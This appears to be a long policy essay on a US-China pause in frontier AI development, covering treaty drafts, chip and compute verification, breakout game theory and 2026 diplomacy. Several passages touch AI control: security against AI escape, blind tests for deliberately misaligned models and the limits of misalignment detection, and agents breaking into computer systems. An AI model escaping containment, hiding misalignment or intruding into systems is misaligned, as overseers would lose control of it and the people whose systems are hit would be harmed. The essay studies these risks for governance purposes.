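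Scientists have sometimes accepted limits voluntarily. At a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California, biologists agreed not to do certain risky experiments with recombinant DNA. MIRI's draft would go much further and stop much of AI researchers' work, perhaps for decades. Governments could soften the effect on them by paying them to do something else. After the Cold War, an international center supported peaceful work by former Soviet weapons scientists so that they would not sell their weapons expertise.

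*AI 2040* avoids most of the secrecy but involves a lot of surveillance. The data centers would keep records of high-risk uses, such as designing robots or studying engineered pandemics. Customers could have complete privacy only with models behind the frontier.

Scher and colleagues reply that a race threatens liberty more, since one to ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence with no real checks on them. If a race is likely to end that way, limits on a few thousand researchers are a small burden by comparison. People who expect AI to remain an ordinary technology, however, would see the proposals as giving governments new powers over science and computing for very little benefit.

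### If the pause collapses

The longer a halt lasts, the more chances it has to break down. *Introducing Plan A* therefore proposes getting as much as possible from the agreement within a decade or two. If the deal fails after years of chip production, the race could resume with far more compute than before, though the alignment research done in the meantime would still be useful.

A collapse of the agreement would be more dangerous under *AI 2040* than under MIRI's draft. By 2035 the companies in the scenario would have AI as good as the top human experts and enormous numbers of chips to run it on. If the deal failed then, each country could immediately use that AI to work on superintelligence. Under MIRI's draft, a country that broke away would start with older models and methods, and with fewer chips if the Council had capped production. It would take longer to build superintelligence,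 so others would have more time to respond.

Scher and colleagues suggest further ways to make leaving the agreement difficult. Each country could hold a switch that permanently disables the other's chips, or the chips could need regular permission from several governments to keep working. The countries could also put their most important data centers in third countries, which could seize them if a country left the agreement. These measures would make a sudden race less likely. But each would let foreign governments shut down computers that much of a country's economy might depend on, and a false alarm could do great damage.

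### Deciding when to stop pausing

Neither proposal defines a test for ending the pause, though MIRI's draft does specify who decides. The Executive Council needs consensus to change the rules, so either the United States or China could prolong the halt. That helps if one of them becomes impatient, but it also lets a country that benefits from the halt prolong it for reasons other than safety. The other country could then leave the halt only by withdrawing from the agreement.

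The *AI 2040* test is harder to design because AI would do much of the research that people have to judge. Good security can stop an AI from escaping, but it cannot prove that the AI would behave well with real power. In the scenario, AIs from different companies and countries watch one another, and the evidence is published so that outside experts can criticise it. *Introducing Plan A* also expresses the hope that researchers will replace today's models with a more mathematical kind of AI whose alignment they can prove. Nobody yet knows how to build one, and a proof would be of little use if it defined alignment badly.

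Researchers in the scenario build deliberately misaligned models for study, and the countries could agree beforehand that a method for detecting misalignment must identify these models in a blind test. Even if a method found all of 100 hidden cases, its true miss rate could be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. It might miss more of the naturally misaligned models, which could differ from the deliberate ones. The test could therefore expose a bad method, but passing it would not justify the near-certainty that the scenario requires.

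A mistaken decision would matter less if people could undo it. 80,000 Hours describes *AI 2040* as a plan for keeping the whole process reversible. Raising the capability ceiling by a small step may be reversible, since companies can go back to older models. Giving AI the final say over nuclear weapons is different, because its purpose is to stop people from overruling the AI. That step would need much stronger evidence than any earlier one.

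### Dismantling chip production

Some critics of *AI 2040* ask why two governments that could agree on so much wouldn't also destroy the chips, the factories and the machines that equip the factories. Scher and colleagues think a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild what it needs to make superintelligence, which would give others ample time to intervene. They decided against destruction in their own draft because they think inspectors can track chips, and because the chips have many safe uses. Some of the same production processes also make smartphone chips.

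Dismantling could also make hidden chips more valuable. If a search missed 1.5% of the world's AI chips, a secret project using them would be small beside the monitored projects, but it would become the largest AI project in the world if governments destroyed all the other chips. Its owner could keep improving its methods while negotiations over a safe restart dragged on.

The countries could reduce this danger by stopping production first and destroying chips only after a thorough search. AI chips typically last only a few years, so a secret project that could not replace its chips would shrink too. This approach would probably be safer than the one in *AI 2040* if inspectors could find nearly all the chips and factories. But it would give up most of the medical and economic benefits that the AI Futures Project hopes will persuade governments to make a deal.

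## Verification, secret advances and how long an agreement can hold

Two governments that distrust each other will hold back only if each can check on the other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a declared model came from the training run its developer describes, confirm that it has the properties the agreement requires, account for everything the known data centers do, and rule out hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips. The RAND working paper, which draws on 18 expert interviews and has not had formal peer review, concludes that states could eventually do all four. However, engineers have yet to build many of the tools or test them against a determined cheat.

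### Checking known data centers

The table combines these findings with those of Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

| Method | What exists today | What needs work | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and inspections | Inspectors could count chips and install cameras now | Access to military sites, records of past sales | Undeclared chips, and what declared chips are doing |
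| Records of training runs | Developers can declare their runs | Secure data centers where both sides can re-run samples | Forged records and small runs |
| Security features built into chips | Some are already common | Designs that withstand a state's engineers | Older chips without the features |
| Devices attached to chips | Prototypes | Manufacture, installation and tests against attack | Banned work disguised as permitted work |
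| Whistleblowers and interviews | Governments could start with little preparation | Protection for people who report on their own state | Small projects run by loyal people |
| Intelligence gathering | States already do it | Ways to prove findings to other countries | Projects that use little power and few people |

Scher and Thiergart would track AI chips from the factory rather than search for secret data centers, because few factories make the chips and several small sites can train one model together. Future chips could report their location by replying to signals from servers in known places. Since nothing travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is within 300 kilometers of the server. But the chip signs its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracts the key can have a different machine reply from the declared site.

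Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing, which a count doesn't show. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which a data center keeps a register of all its work, inspectors re-run samples of it, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. This is harder when the limit on training runs is low, because inspectors then have to account for almost every chip-hour. A data center with 100,000 H100 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At half the chips' top speed, a training run at the limit of 10^24 operations in MIRI's draft agreement takes about 280,000 chip-hours, or 0.4% of the total. A run a hundred times as large would take 39%.

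Another method is to make large training runs physically impractical. Inspectors could divide a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry answers to customers, but not the data that chips need to exchange to train a large model together. Inspectors would need to see the wiring but none of the code. Because the method restricts training models but not running them, it becomes less useful as developers make existing models more capable by letting them work longer on each problem.

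Devices attached to the chips could check the work more directly. In one design, a tamper-proof processor beside each AI chip takes snapshots of the chip's memory and compares them with the declared work. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably design and test a version in under two years and add it to existing chips. In August 2026, Barnett wrote in *The Closing Window* that chip-monitoring methods still had to get beyond prototypes and demonstrations. If neither side trusts the devices, the last resort is to switch off the chips, which also ends any useful work they were doing, and let the rival's inspectors confirm that the chips have no power.

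Whistleblowers and interviews need almost no new technology, but they work best against large projects. If each person on a secret project has a 0.1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that somebody reports it that year is 63% for a project of 1,000 people and 3% for a project of 30.

Most of the technical methods for verification need years of development, so work on them has to start well before an agreement does. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommended in 2026 that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

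### Hidden chips and hidden models

Inspectors can account for every hour at declared sites and still miss a project elsewhere. Barnett, who co-wrote MIRI's draft, points out that smuggled chips may leave no sales or financial records. Governments that expect an agreement may stockpile chips beforehand. They may also refuse to let anyone into military data centers, and then even an honest government cannot prove that it is hiding nothing. Satellite images, electricity use and supply records can provide some of the missing evidence.

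The number of missing chips matters more than their share. If a search for the equivalent of 20 million H100s missed 1.5% of them, the share that the AI Futures Project thinks might escape, the equivalent of 300,000 H100s would remain. Linked together, those chips could reach MIRI's training limit of 10^24 operations in under an hour, so the limit would hardly restrict a project that had them. New chips are much easier to track than old ones, so there are fewer untracked chips to find if an agreement starts earlier.

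Developers can also spread training over many small sites. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic that such training produces, though a skilled adversary might disguise that traffic. Training on ordinary phones and computers is a smaller worry for now. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that training one frontier model this way would take 5 to 10% of all such devices in the world, which nobody could do secretly. But if the compute needed to train the same model falls each year to a third of the previous year's level, the share drops below half a percent in three years.

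Hidden copies of a dangerous model would be even harder to deal with. A model that takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train may run on only a few. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training produces many copies. Barnett calls the verified deletion of a model an unsolved problem. A country could destroy every copy it had and still be unable to prove it. This supports MIRI's case for stopping before anyone trains such a model, and it is a serious problem for *AI 2040*, in which both countries have expert-level AI during the pause.

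### Research on a few chips

Researchers can also improve training methods without a large training run. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute was used in the original experiments behind 36 innovations in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A quarter of the innovations took a negligible number of operations. About half would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to eight H100 chips, or to the number of operations used to train the 2019 model GPT-2.

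The transformer, the most important of these innovations, took about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight chips. MIRI's draft allows clusters of up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites, and such a cluster could do that many operations in about 40 minutes. Inspectors who watch only large data centers would therefore be unable to notice a similar discovery.

The estimates leave out failed experiments and the later work of showing that an idea still helps in a large model, which often takes far more compute. A secret team might get stuck at that later stage. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that better methods help large models much more than small ones. It cites an estimate of a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency over a decade, but finds that the gain could be only about 20-fold at 10^16 operations. A team with a few chips might therefore be unable to tell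 that its idea was valuable. Experiments are also getting bigger. In Barnett's data, the operations used for each innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that used almost none.

To enforce a research ban, governments would have to monitor people as well as chips. They could interview researchers regularly and watch for well-known ones disappearing into secret programs. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would also examine the methods used in permitted training runs, since an unfamiliar method would be a sign of banned research. These measures become much less effective once AI can do the research itself, because AI systems don't give secret work away as human researchers can by resigning, talking to journalists or moving house.

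### What better methods do to a fixed limit

As methods improve, the compute needed for a given level of ability falls each year, by a factor that ranges from 3 to 60 in the studies Barnett cites. The table applies three rates in this range to a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today, the most that MIRI's draft allows. The last column gives the time until anyone could train that model with 10^22 operations, which the draft permits without approval.

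| Yearly fall in compute needed | Operations needed after one year | Time until 10^22 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^23 | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 10^23 | 2 years |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^22 | 1.1 years |

At the fastest rate, negotiators would have to lower the limit many times during a pause of a few years, and it would soon apply to computers in ordinary offices. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) reports that the *AI 2040* plan assumes about ten years before untrackable compute is enough. Even at the slowest rate in the table, ten years of progress in methods would reduce the operations needed for a run from 10^26 to about 1.7 × 10^21, which 16 H100s could finish in a little over a day. The plan therefore depends on keeping that progress well below its past rate.

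The rate at which AI methods improve is hard to measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for newer models that match an older model's ability with less compute, but it has too few models to tell whether progress depends on scale. *GATE* (2025), which describes an economic model of AI automation, notes that methods may improve faster at reproducing abilities AI already has than at producing new ones. That would be bad for a pause, since a secret project could catch up with the best existing models by reproducing what others had built. But these trends come from years when researchers had more compute every year and published much of what they found. A pause that restricted compute and publication would probably slow progress, though nobody knows by how much.

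### When inspections help an attacker

A government that plans to keep its promises may still refuse inspections because they could help a rival attack it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main reason states seldom agree to limit weapons. Inspections have to reveal enough to show that a country is complying without revealing so much that they endanger it, and sometimes no level of inspection does both.

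Their model shows why spying alone may not be enough. If payoffs in the near future count as much as those today, a deal without inspectors holds when

[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

where λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that spies notice an attempt that hasn't succeeded yet, S is what the deal saves both countries together, G is what the cheat gains by succeeding, and k is what an attempt costs. The left side is what the cheat can expect to lose, because a successful attempt also becomes public and ends the deal. Suppose λ is 5%, S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1. The right side is then 2, so the chance of losing the deal has to be at least 20%, and spies have to notice about 16% of unsuccessful attempts. If they would notice only 5%, the countries need inspectors. But inspectors may also learn where the country is weak, and if that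 makes an attack attractive enough, the inspecting country will break the deal itself.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three cases that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iraq had no weapons programs left to hide, but the inspections never convinced the world of that, and this contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, France insisted on inspections to make sure Germany stayed weaker, while Britain resisted them because it feared exposing its own weaknesses. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards. During the Cold War, most agreements likewise limited only weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

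Barnett cites the START treaties as a more hopeful precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Coe and Vaynman also find that the superpowers agreed to inspections in the rare cases where they thought inspectors would learn little beyond whether the inspected side was complying.

The location of a large AI data center is hardly a secret, but an inspector inside could learn much more, such as how to disable the power supply, which employees to recruit, or how to copy the model. Devices that only confirm whether a rule has been kept would reveal far less, and if they work, AI could be easier to inspect than most weapons. These devices aren't ready, so Scher and Thiergart propose physical access as a substitute. The earliest agreements would therefore need the most intrusive inspections, at the time when the two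 countries trust each other least.

### The price of deterrence in Gan's model

Even good inspections take time to find a violation. A breakout is a return to capability research by a party to an agreement, and the response window is the time the other country has to detect and answer it before it becomes decisive. Gan's game asks how much monitoring two countries need to prevent secret breakouts, and whether they would pay for it. Each country can pause or advance, with these payoffs:

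| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

The numbers come from simple assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country and full strategic control is worth 4. The countries share control equally if both pause or both race, and a country that breaks out unanswered gets all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The payoffs are therefore

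both pause: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5

one breaks out unanswered: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2

both race: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0

one waits while the other advances: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race. Gan admits that no evidence guides the values of survival and control.

Now suppose that monitoring would uncover a breakout at an average rate of m findings a month. The chance of catching it within a response window of w months is 1 − e^(−m × w). If the rival catches it in time, the rival restarts its own program, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. The cheat then gets 1.0 as well. If nobody catches it, it gets 3.2. A breakout is no better than the 2.5 from cooperating when the chance of escaping detection is at most

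(2.5 − 1.0) / (3.2 − 1.0) = 68%

This requires m × w to be at least 0.383. With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.032, which means an average wait of at most 31 months for a finding.

Countries will also accept monitoring only if it costs them no more than they gain from the agreement. Gan sets the cost to each country at 27 × m, where m is the number of findings a month, and each gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing. Monitoring is therefore worthwhile only up to 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556, findings a month. At that level, it deters a breakout only if the window is at least 0.383 / 0.0556, or 6.89, months. With a shorter window, the countries could still monitor enough to deter a breakout, but the cost would exceed their gain from cooperating.

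### Why the window shrinks

The follower's catch-up time sets the response window, which is 12 months when the pause begins.

| Month of the pause | Response window | Findings a month needed | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
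| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

While the agreement holds, both countries' best models stay the same, so the visible gap between them doesn't change, but chip factories keep running. If compute doubles every six months, a country that breaks out in month 24 has 16 times as much compute as one that breaks out on the first day, and by Gan's formula its own research goes four times as fast. What it learns from the leader's existing work doesn't speed up, so the window for detecting a violation shrinks to about half its length rather than a quarter. Inspectors who need ten months to find a violation would be fast enough if it began on the first day, but too slow if it began after a year.

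The window falls to 6.89 months in month 18.9, and after that each country gets less from cooperating than the 1.0 it would get from racing. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation needs a window of only 3.45 months and lasts through month 31.8 of a planned 36-month pause. By then, the pause would end before a new breakout could succeed, so the game no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, cooperation needs a window of 13.8 months and never starts.

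Cooperation ends sooner if the leader takes longer to restart its program, in month 14.8 if it needs one month and in month 10.9 if it needs two. It also ends in month 10.9 if compute doubles every three months instead of six. When rivals are closer in strength, cooperation generally ends even sooner.

Gan's monitoring cost of 27 covers only the resources spent. It excludes the danger, described by Coe and Vaynman, that inspections can expose a country to attack. If a government gave that danger as much weight as those resources, the total would double and no agreement could begin.

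### Making an agreement last longer

Cheaper monitoring helps most directly, but the countries could also stop adding chips. The window in Gan's model would then stay at 12 months, unless someone secretly improved the methods. MIRI's draft allows for such a halt, whereas chip production continues in *AI 2040*.

Tight control over existing chips would also help. Gan assumes that the follower breaks out with all the compute it would normally use for research. If inspectors could limit a secret project to 1.5% of that compute, its own research would run at about 12% of the usual pace. The simpler formula for catch-up time then gives about 26 months instead of 12, even if the project learned from the leader's work as fast as before. Counting chips is therefore useful even if it never exposes a secret project, as long as a country cannot openly seize its declared chips and put them back to work.

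The agreement could also require both countries to do the same amount of safety research and let each other check it. In Gan's takeoff model, this lowers the chance of catastrophe during and after a 36-month joint pause by about a third. Applying the same reduction to the game lowers the risk under cooperation from 10% to 6.8% and raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. A breakout is then slightly less tempting, so a window of 5.44 months is enough and cooperation lasts until month 25.5. The extra time disappears if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

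### Why deterrence may not be enough

With just enough monitoring to deter a breakout, an attempt would still succeed 68% of the time. Deterrence works in the game because a country that cooperates already gets most of what it could win by cheating. A government that valued control more highly, or thought it was better than average at hiding, would take the chance. Reducing the success rate of a breakout on the first day to 10% would require 0.19 findings a month and lower each country's payoff by 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating. Even with the most monitoring both countries would accept, a breakout on that day would succeed 51% of the time.

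Racing also remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither country gains by pausing alone. A country that expects its rival to advance gets 1.0 by advancing too and less by pausing, even if it sincerely intended to cooperate. With somewhat more monitoring than the minimum, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each country does best by matching the other's choice, so a rumor of cheating may be enough to end an agreement.

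A follower may also gain less from a breakout than Gan assumes. In his takeoff model, a follower that cheats from the first day of the 36-month pause overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes takeoff first, in month 39.6. The breakout is decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for example in a war. Otherwise, the agreement could be safer than it looks from the dates.

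The dates depend even more on how dangerous governments think a race is. When Gan replaces the chosen risks with those from his takeoff model, racing carries an 80% chance of catastrophe and a completed joint pause 2.3%. At first, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart would not deter the rival. After six months of safety research, a race is safe enough for the threat to be believable, and cooperation is possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If takeoff at full speed carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the threat is believable from the start, but the agreement offers so little benefit that it lasts only until month 0.1, or about three days.

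## Whether the United States and China would agree

Even good monitoring is useless unless both governments want an agreement. American and Chinese officials have discussed the dangers of AI since 2023, and their presidents have reached several understandings. None of them restricts how fast either country may develop AI.

### Four degrees of cooperation

Two governments can cooperate on AI without giving up much. Talks commit them to almost nothing. A warning system requires more, because each government has to admit to serious accidents and may reveal weaknesses by doing so. Limits on use rule out certain applications, such as letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, but a country can still build any model it likes. MIRI and the AI Futures Project propose limits on development, which restrict the models themselves.

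| Form of cooperation | US-China steps so far | Effect on the pace of AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Talking | Woodside in 2023, Geneva in 2024, several rounds in 2026 | None |
| Warning of incidents | A channel agreed in September 2026 | None directly |
| Limiting uses | Nuclear weapons in 2024, major military operations in 2026 | None |
| Limiting development | None | Would slow it |

Only limits on development buy time directly, but weaker steps, such as warning each other about accidents, could help prepare for those limits. The US government would have to make its own companies report dangerous accidents before it could warn China about them, and it would need technical staff to judge the reports. Anyone enforcing a slowdown would need similar reports and skills.

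Shared testing might go a little further. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If both countries then required long tests, customers would get new models later. But the companies could keep using them for their own research during the tests, so progress towards superintelligence might hardly slow.

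### Talks under Biden

The United States and China held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in 2023 in Woodside, near San Francisco. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel for AI, and the two sides agreed to begin working on one in Switzerland the next year.

The Geneva talks of 2024 went badly. Four people who attended told the newspaper that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese officials treated the danger of runaway AI as an academic question and soon turned to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, says one reason is that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". He says another is that they were less convinced than the Americans that human-level AI was coming, so losing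 control of it seemed abstract to them.

Better evidence could change Chinese officials' minds if they mainly doubted the danger, but it would achieve little if they mainly suspected a trap, unless the terms also bound the United States in a way that China could check. The suspicion has some basis, since a freeze that let each country keep its existing models would leave the United States with the better ones. However, Sullivan represented the American side, and the Chinese participants may remember the talks differently.

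In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed in Peru that people, not AI, must control the use of nuclear weapons. Sullivan regards this as the first proof that the two countries could agree on anything about AI. But neither government had an obvious reason to let AI launch its nuclear weapons, so each would probably have kept people in charge whatever the other did. The agreement therefore didn't need inspectors, as a slowdown in AI development would.

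Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks, but it favored a more hands-off approach to AI and did not seem very interested.

### Three summits in 2026

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview revived that interest. Many people in government and industry saw the model as an unprecedented cyberweapon that could break into government databases, banks and hospitals. In May 2026, shortly before Trump's state visit to Beijing, officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals had led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel. The visit achieved little on AI. Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the two sides signed nothing.

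The United States and China held another round of talks just before Xi visited Washington in September, even though Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). On 25 September the White House announced the Super Intelligence Dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The purpose of the dialogue is "to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese government confirmed the channel, and the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

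Neither government has explained how the incident channel would work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Both governments would have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they report it. Kyle Chan expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

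With a threshold that high, the United States would probably not have told China about the Hugging Face attack, which hit an American company and hurt nobody. Yet that attack was among the clearest signs that developers were losing control of their agents. A lower threshold would give both governments earlier evidence of danger, but would also require them to reveal more about their companies' most advanced models. Triolo thinks that the channel could stay useful when tensions are high, but that its survival depends on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

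The channel's main benefit may be preventing an accidental war. If an American agent attacked a Chinese power grid by mistake, a quick and believable explanation might stop China from retaliating.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent announced their understanding that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". VOA notes that this understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that the two governments have not defined a major action or explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from Centrum.cz, asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation and leave the individual strikes to AI. It also finds that the Chinese foreign ministry's account refers only to human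 control of AI in general and does not mention limits on military systems.

This promise covers more than the nuclear accord did, and it is harder to keep. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. An army that waits for human approval could lose to one that doesn't, and it is harder for an inspector to check whether a human made a decision than to count chips. The United States is also preparing for this kind of war. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, reports that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth in September announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, while Congress has not passed two bills meant to preserve human judgment in military uses of AI.

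On 20 November, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI because the technology "may be too super". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what the guardrails would cover or when the two countries would negotiate them. The guardrails could be anything from another hotline to a limit on training.

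### What the two governments want

Trump announced the guardrails one day after telling the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. The two positions are compatible if he objects to worldwide rules but not to rules he negotiates with Xi. In an interview after the summit, he said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he would not accept rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value.

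By that standard, he might accept rules against hacking or careless testing. He would probably reject a slowdown long enough to matter, because investors value AI companies for the stronger models they expect them to build. Frudd also quotes him as saying that "whoever wins SI [super intelligence] wins", which suggests he would be reluctant to give up any of the American lead.

Bessent tries to keep safety and competition separate. In his speech of 10 November, he wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but he warned against illusions about the differences between the countries. After Shenzhen, he said that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, and he called American laboratories' lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. This separation works for hotlines and military rules, but not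 if safety requires slower research, because any agreement would then have to restrict the competition itself.

Xi has consistently asked for AI to stay under human control. In July 2026 he called for shared rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). According to the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump also called for cooperation, but the account describes no agreed safety mechanism. In September, *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Chinese account emphasized preventing the misuse and abuse of AI. A government could use those words to support a halt in development or only a ban on using AI for fraud.

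Chinese experts want the summits to produce results on more than AI safety. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that officials should now put the presidents' understandings into practice. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said the United States must take concrete steps to undo the harm from its new chip restrictions. China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Chinese negotiators brought up chips in Geneva two years earlier and would almost certainly do so again in any talks about limiting AI development.

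Scott Kennedy, an adviser at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, believes China mainly wants to use AI throughout its economy. If he is right, China would give up little by promising not to build superintelligence. Chinese officials could also argue that the Americans should slow down first, because they are the ones trying to build it.

Many Americans doubt that China is so uninterested. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, says some wonder whether it has a secret program in the mountains. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, thinks China is behind because it lacks the means to keep up, not because it chose a different goal. He says Mythos impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". Money is part of the problem, as well as chips. In May 2026, Sheehan put OpenAI's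 value at around $800 billion, compared with about $20 billion for leading publicly traded Chinese AI companies.

Remler also reports an American version of the fear that Sullivan describes. American officials have come to believe that some earlier agreements with China, including those on its entry into the World Trade Organization and on cybersecurity, put American companies at a disadvantage. The Los Angeles Times suggests that China could again emphasize that it is behind to win concessions. Each side therefore has reason to suspect that the other wants a slowdown for its own advantage. An agreement that set the same measurable limits for both countries would ease some of that suspicion, but Americans could still object that equal limits help the country that is behind.

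### Pressure in the United States

Some of the pressure to slow down comes from within the companies. The employees' open letter on pacing AI, from July 2026, carries weight because most signatories stand to gain if their employers succeed. But the number of signatures doesn't reliably show how many people want a pause, since some signatories, such as Dean Ball, would accept faster progress than today's.

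In November, Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over AI a thousand times smarter than people. VOA reports that he wants researchers to leave the current path, although he doesn't go as far as Representative Ansari, who shared his essay and called for a pause before 2027. Meta is still building more powerful models.

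In the November midterm elections, voters from both parties opposed unlimited construction of data centers. They objected mostly to local problems such as noise and environmental damage, but a shortage of data centers would also slow AI research somewhat. Trump answered that communities should make companies pay instead of rejecting data centers, and he threatened to penalize companies that build abroad. If American voters slow construction while China continues, they will shorten the American lead without gaining much time for safety.

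Many American officials and politicians still see AI as a race that the first country to reach human-level AI will win outright. In May, Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI center at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI. The White House announced a formal dialogue four months later, so opinion in Washington can change quickly, although giving up a lead is harder than agreeing to talk.

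The White House accord offers a compromise in which companies accept more supervision without having to slow down. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met the six signatories on 3 December to set dates. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to have their internal teams and outside auditors in place and to announce how they will keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for these controls, and they aim to hold their board reviews by then.

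Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House has considered making the accord legally binding. Binding audits could supply the incident reports needed for a channel with China and would make it harder for a company to hide a dangerous model from its own government. But the accord does not apply to Chinese companies.

### What warnings have changed

The alarm about Mythos restarted talks with China and also led to an executive order on advanced AI, which Trump signed on 2 June. According to the consultancy EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026), the order's aims include protecting government and private computer systems, guarding American technology against theft, and reducing burdensome regulation. None of the aims EY lists is to slow AI down. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the order an important step, according to Fortune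 (2026). Their approval suggests that the order required little of them that they did not already want to do.

The White House accord and the incident channel followed the Hugging Face attack by about two months, although the timing alone does not prove the attack caused them. In November, after a series of technology outages, Trump replaced the White House's cyber director. Governments have responded to warnings with better computer security, audits, and ways to talk to each other. These are sensible responses to hacking, the main form the danger has taken so far. If the deeper problem is that nobody knows how to align more capable models, stronger defenses against hackers will not solve it.

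A worse incident might change more minds. Liao expects military AI to make fatal mistakes repeatedly until one is catastrophic enough to make everyone reconsider. But that catastrophe might come too late if AI is improving as fast as Gan's model assumes. It could also make an agreement less likely. If an American AI agent shut down Chinese hospitals, Chinese leaders might suspect an attack and decide that they needed stronger AI.

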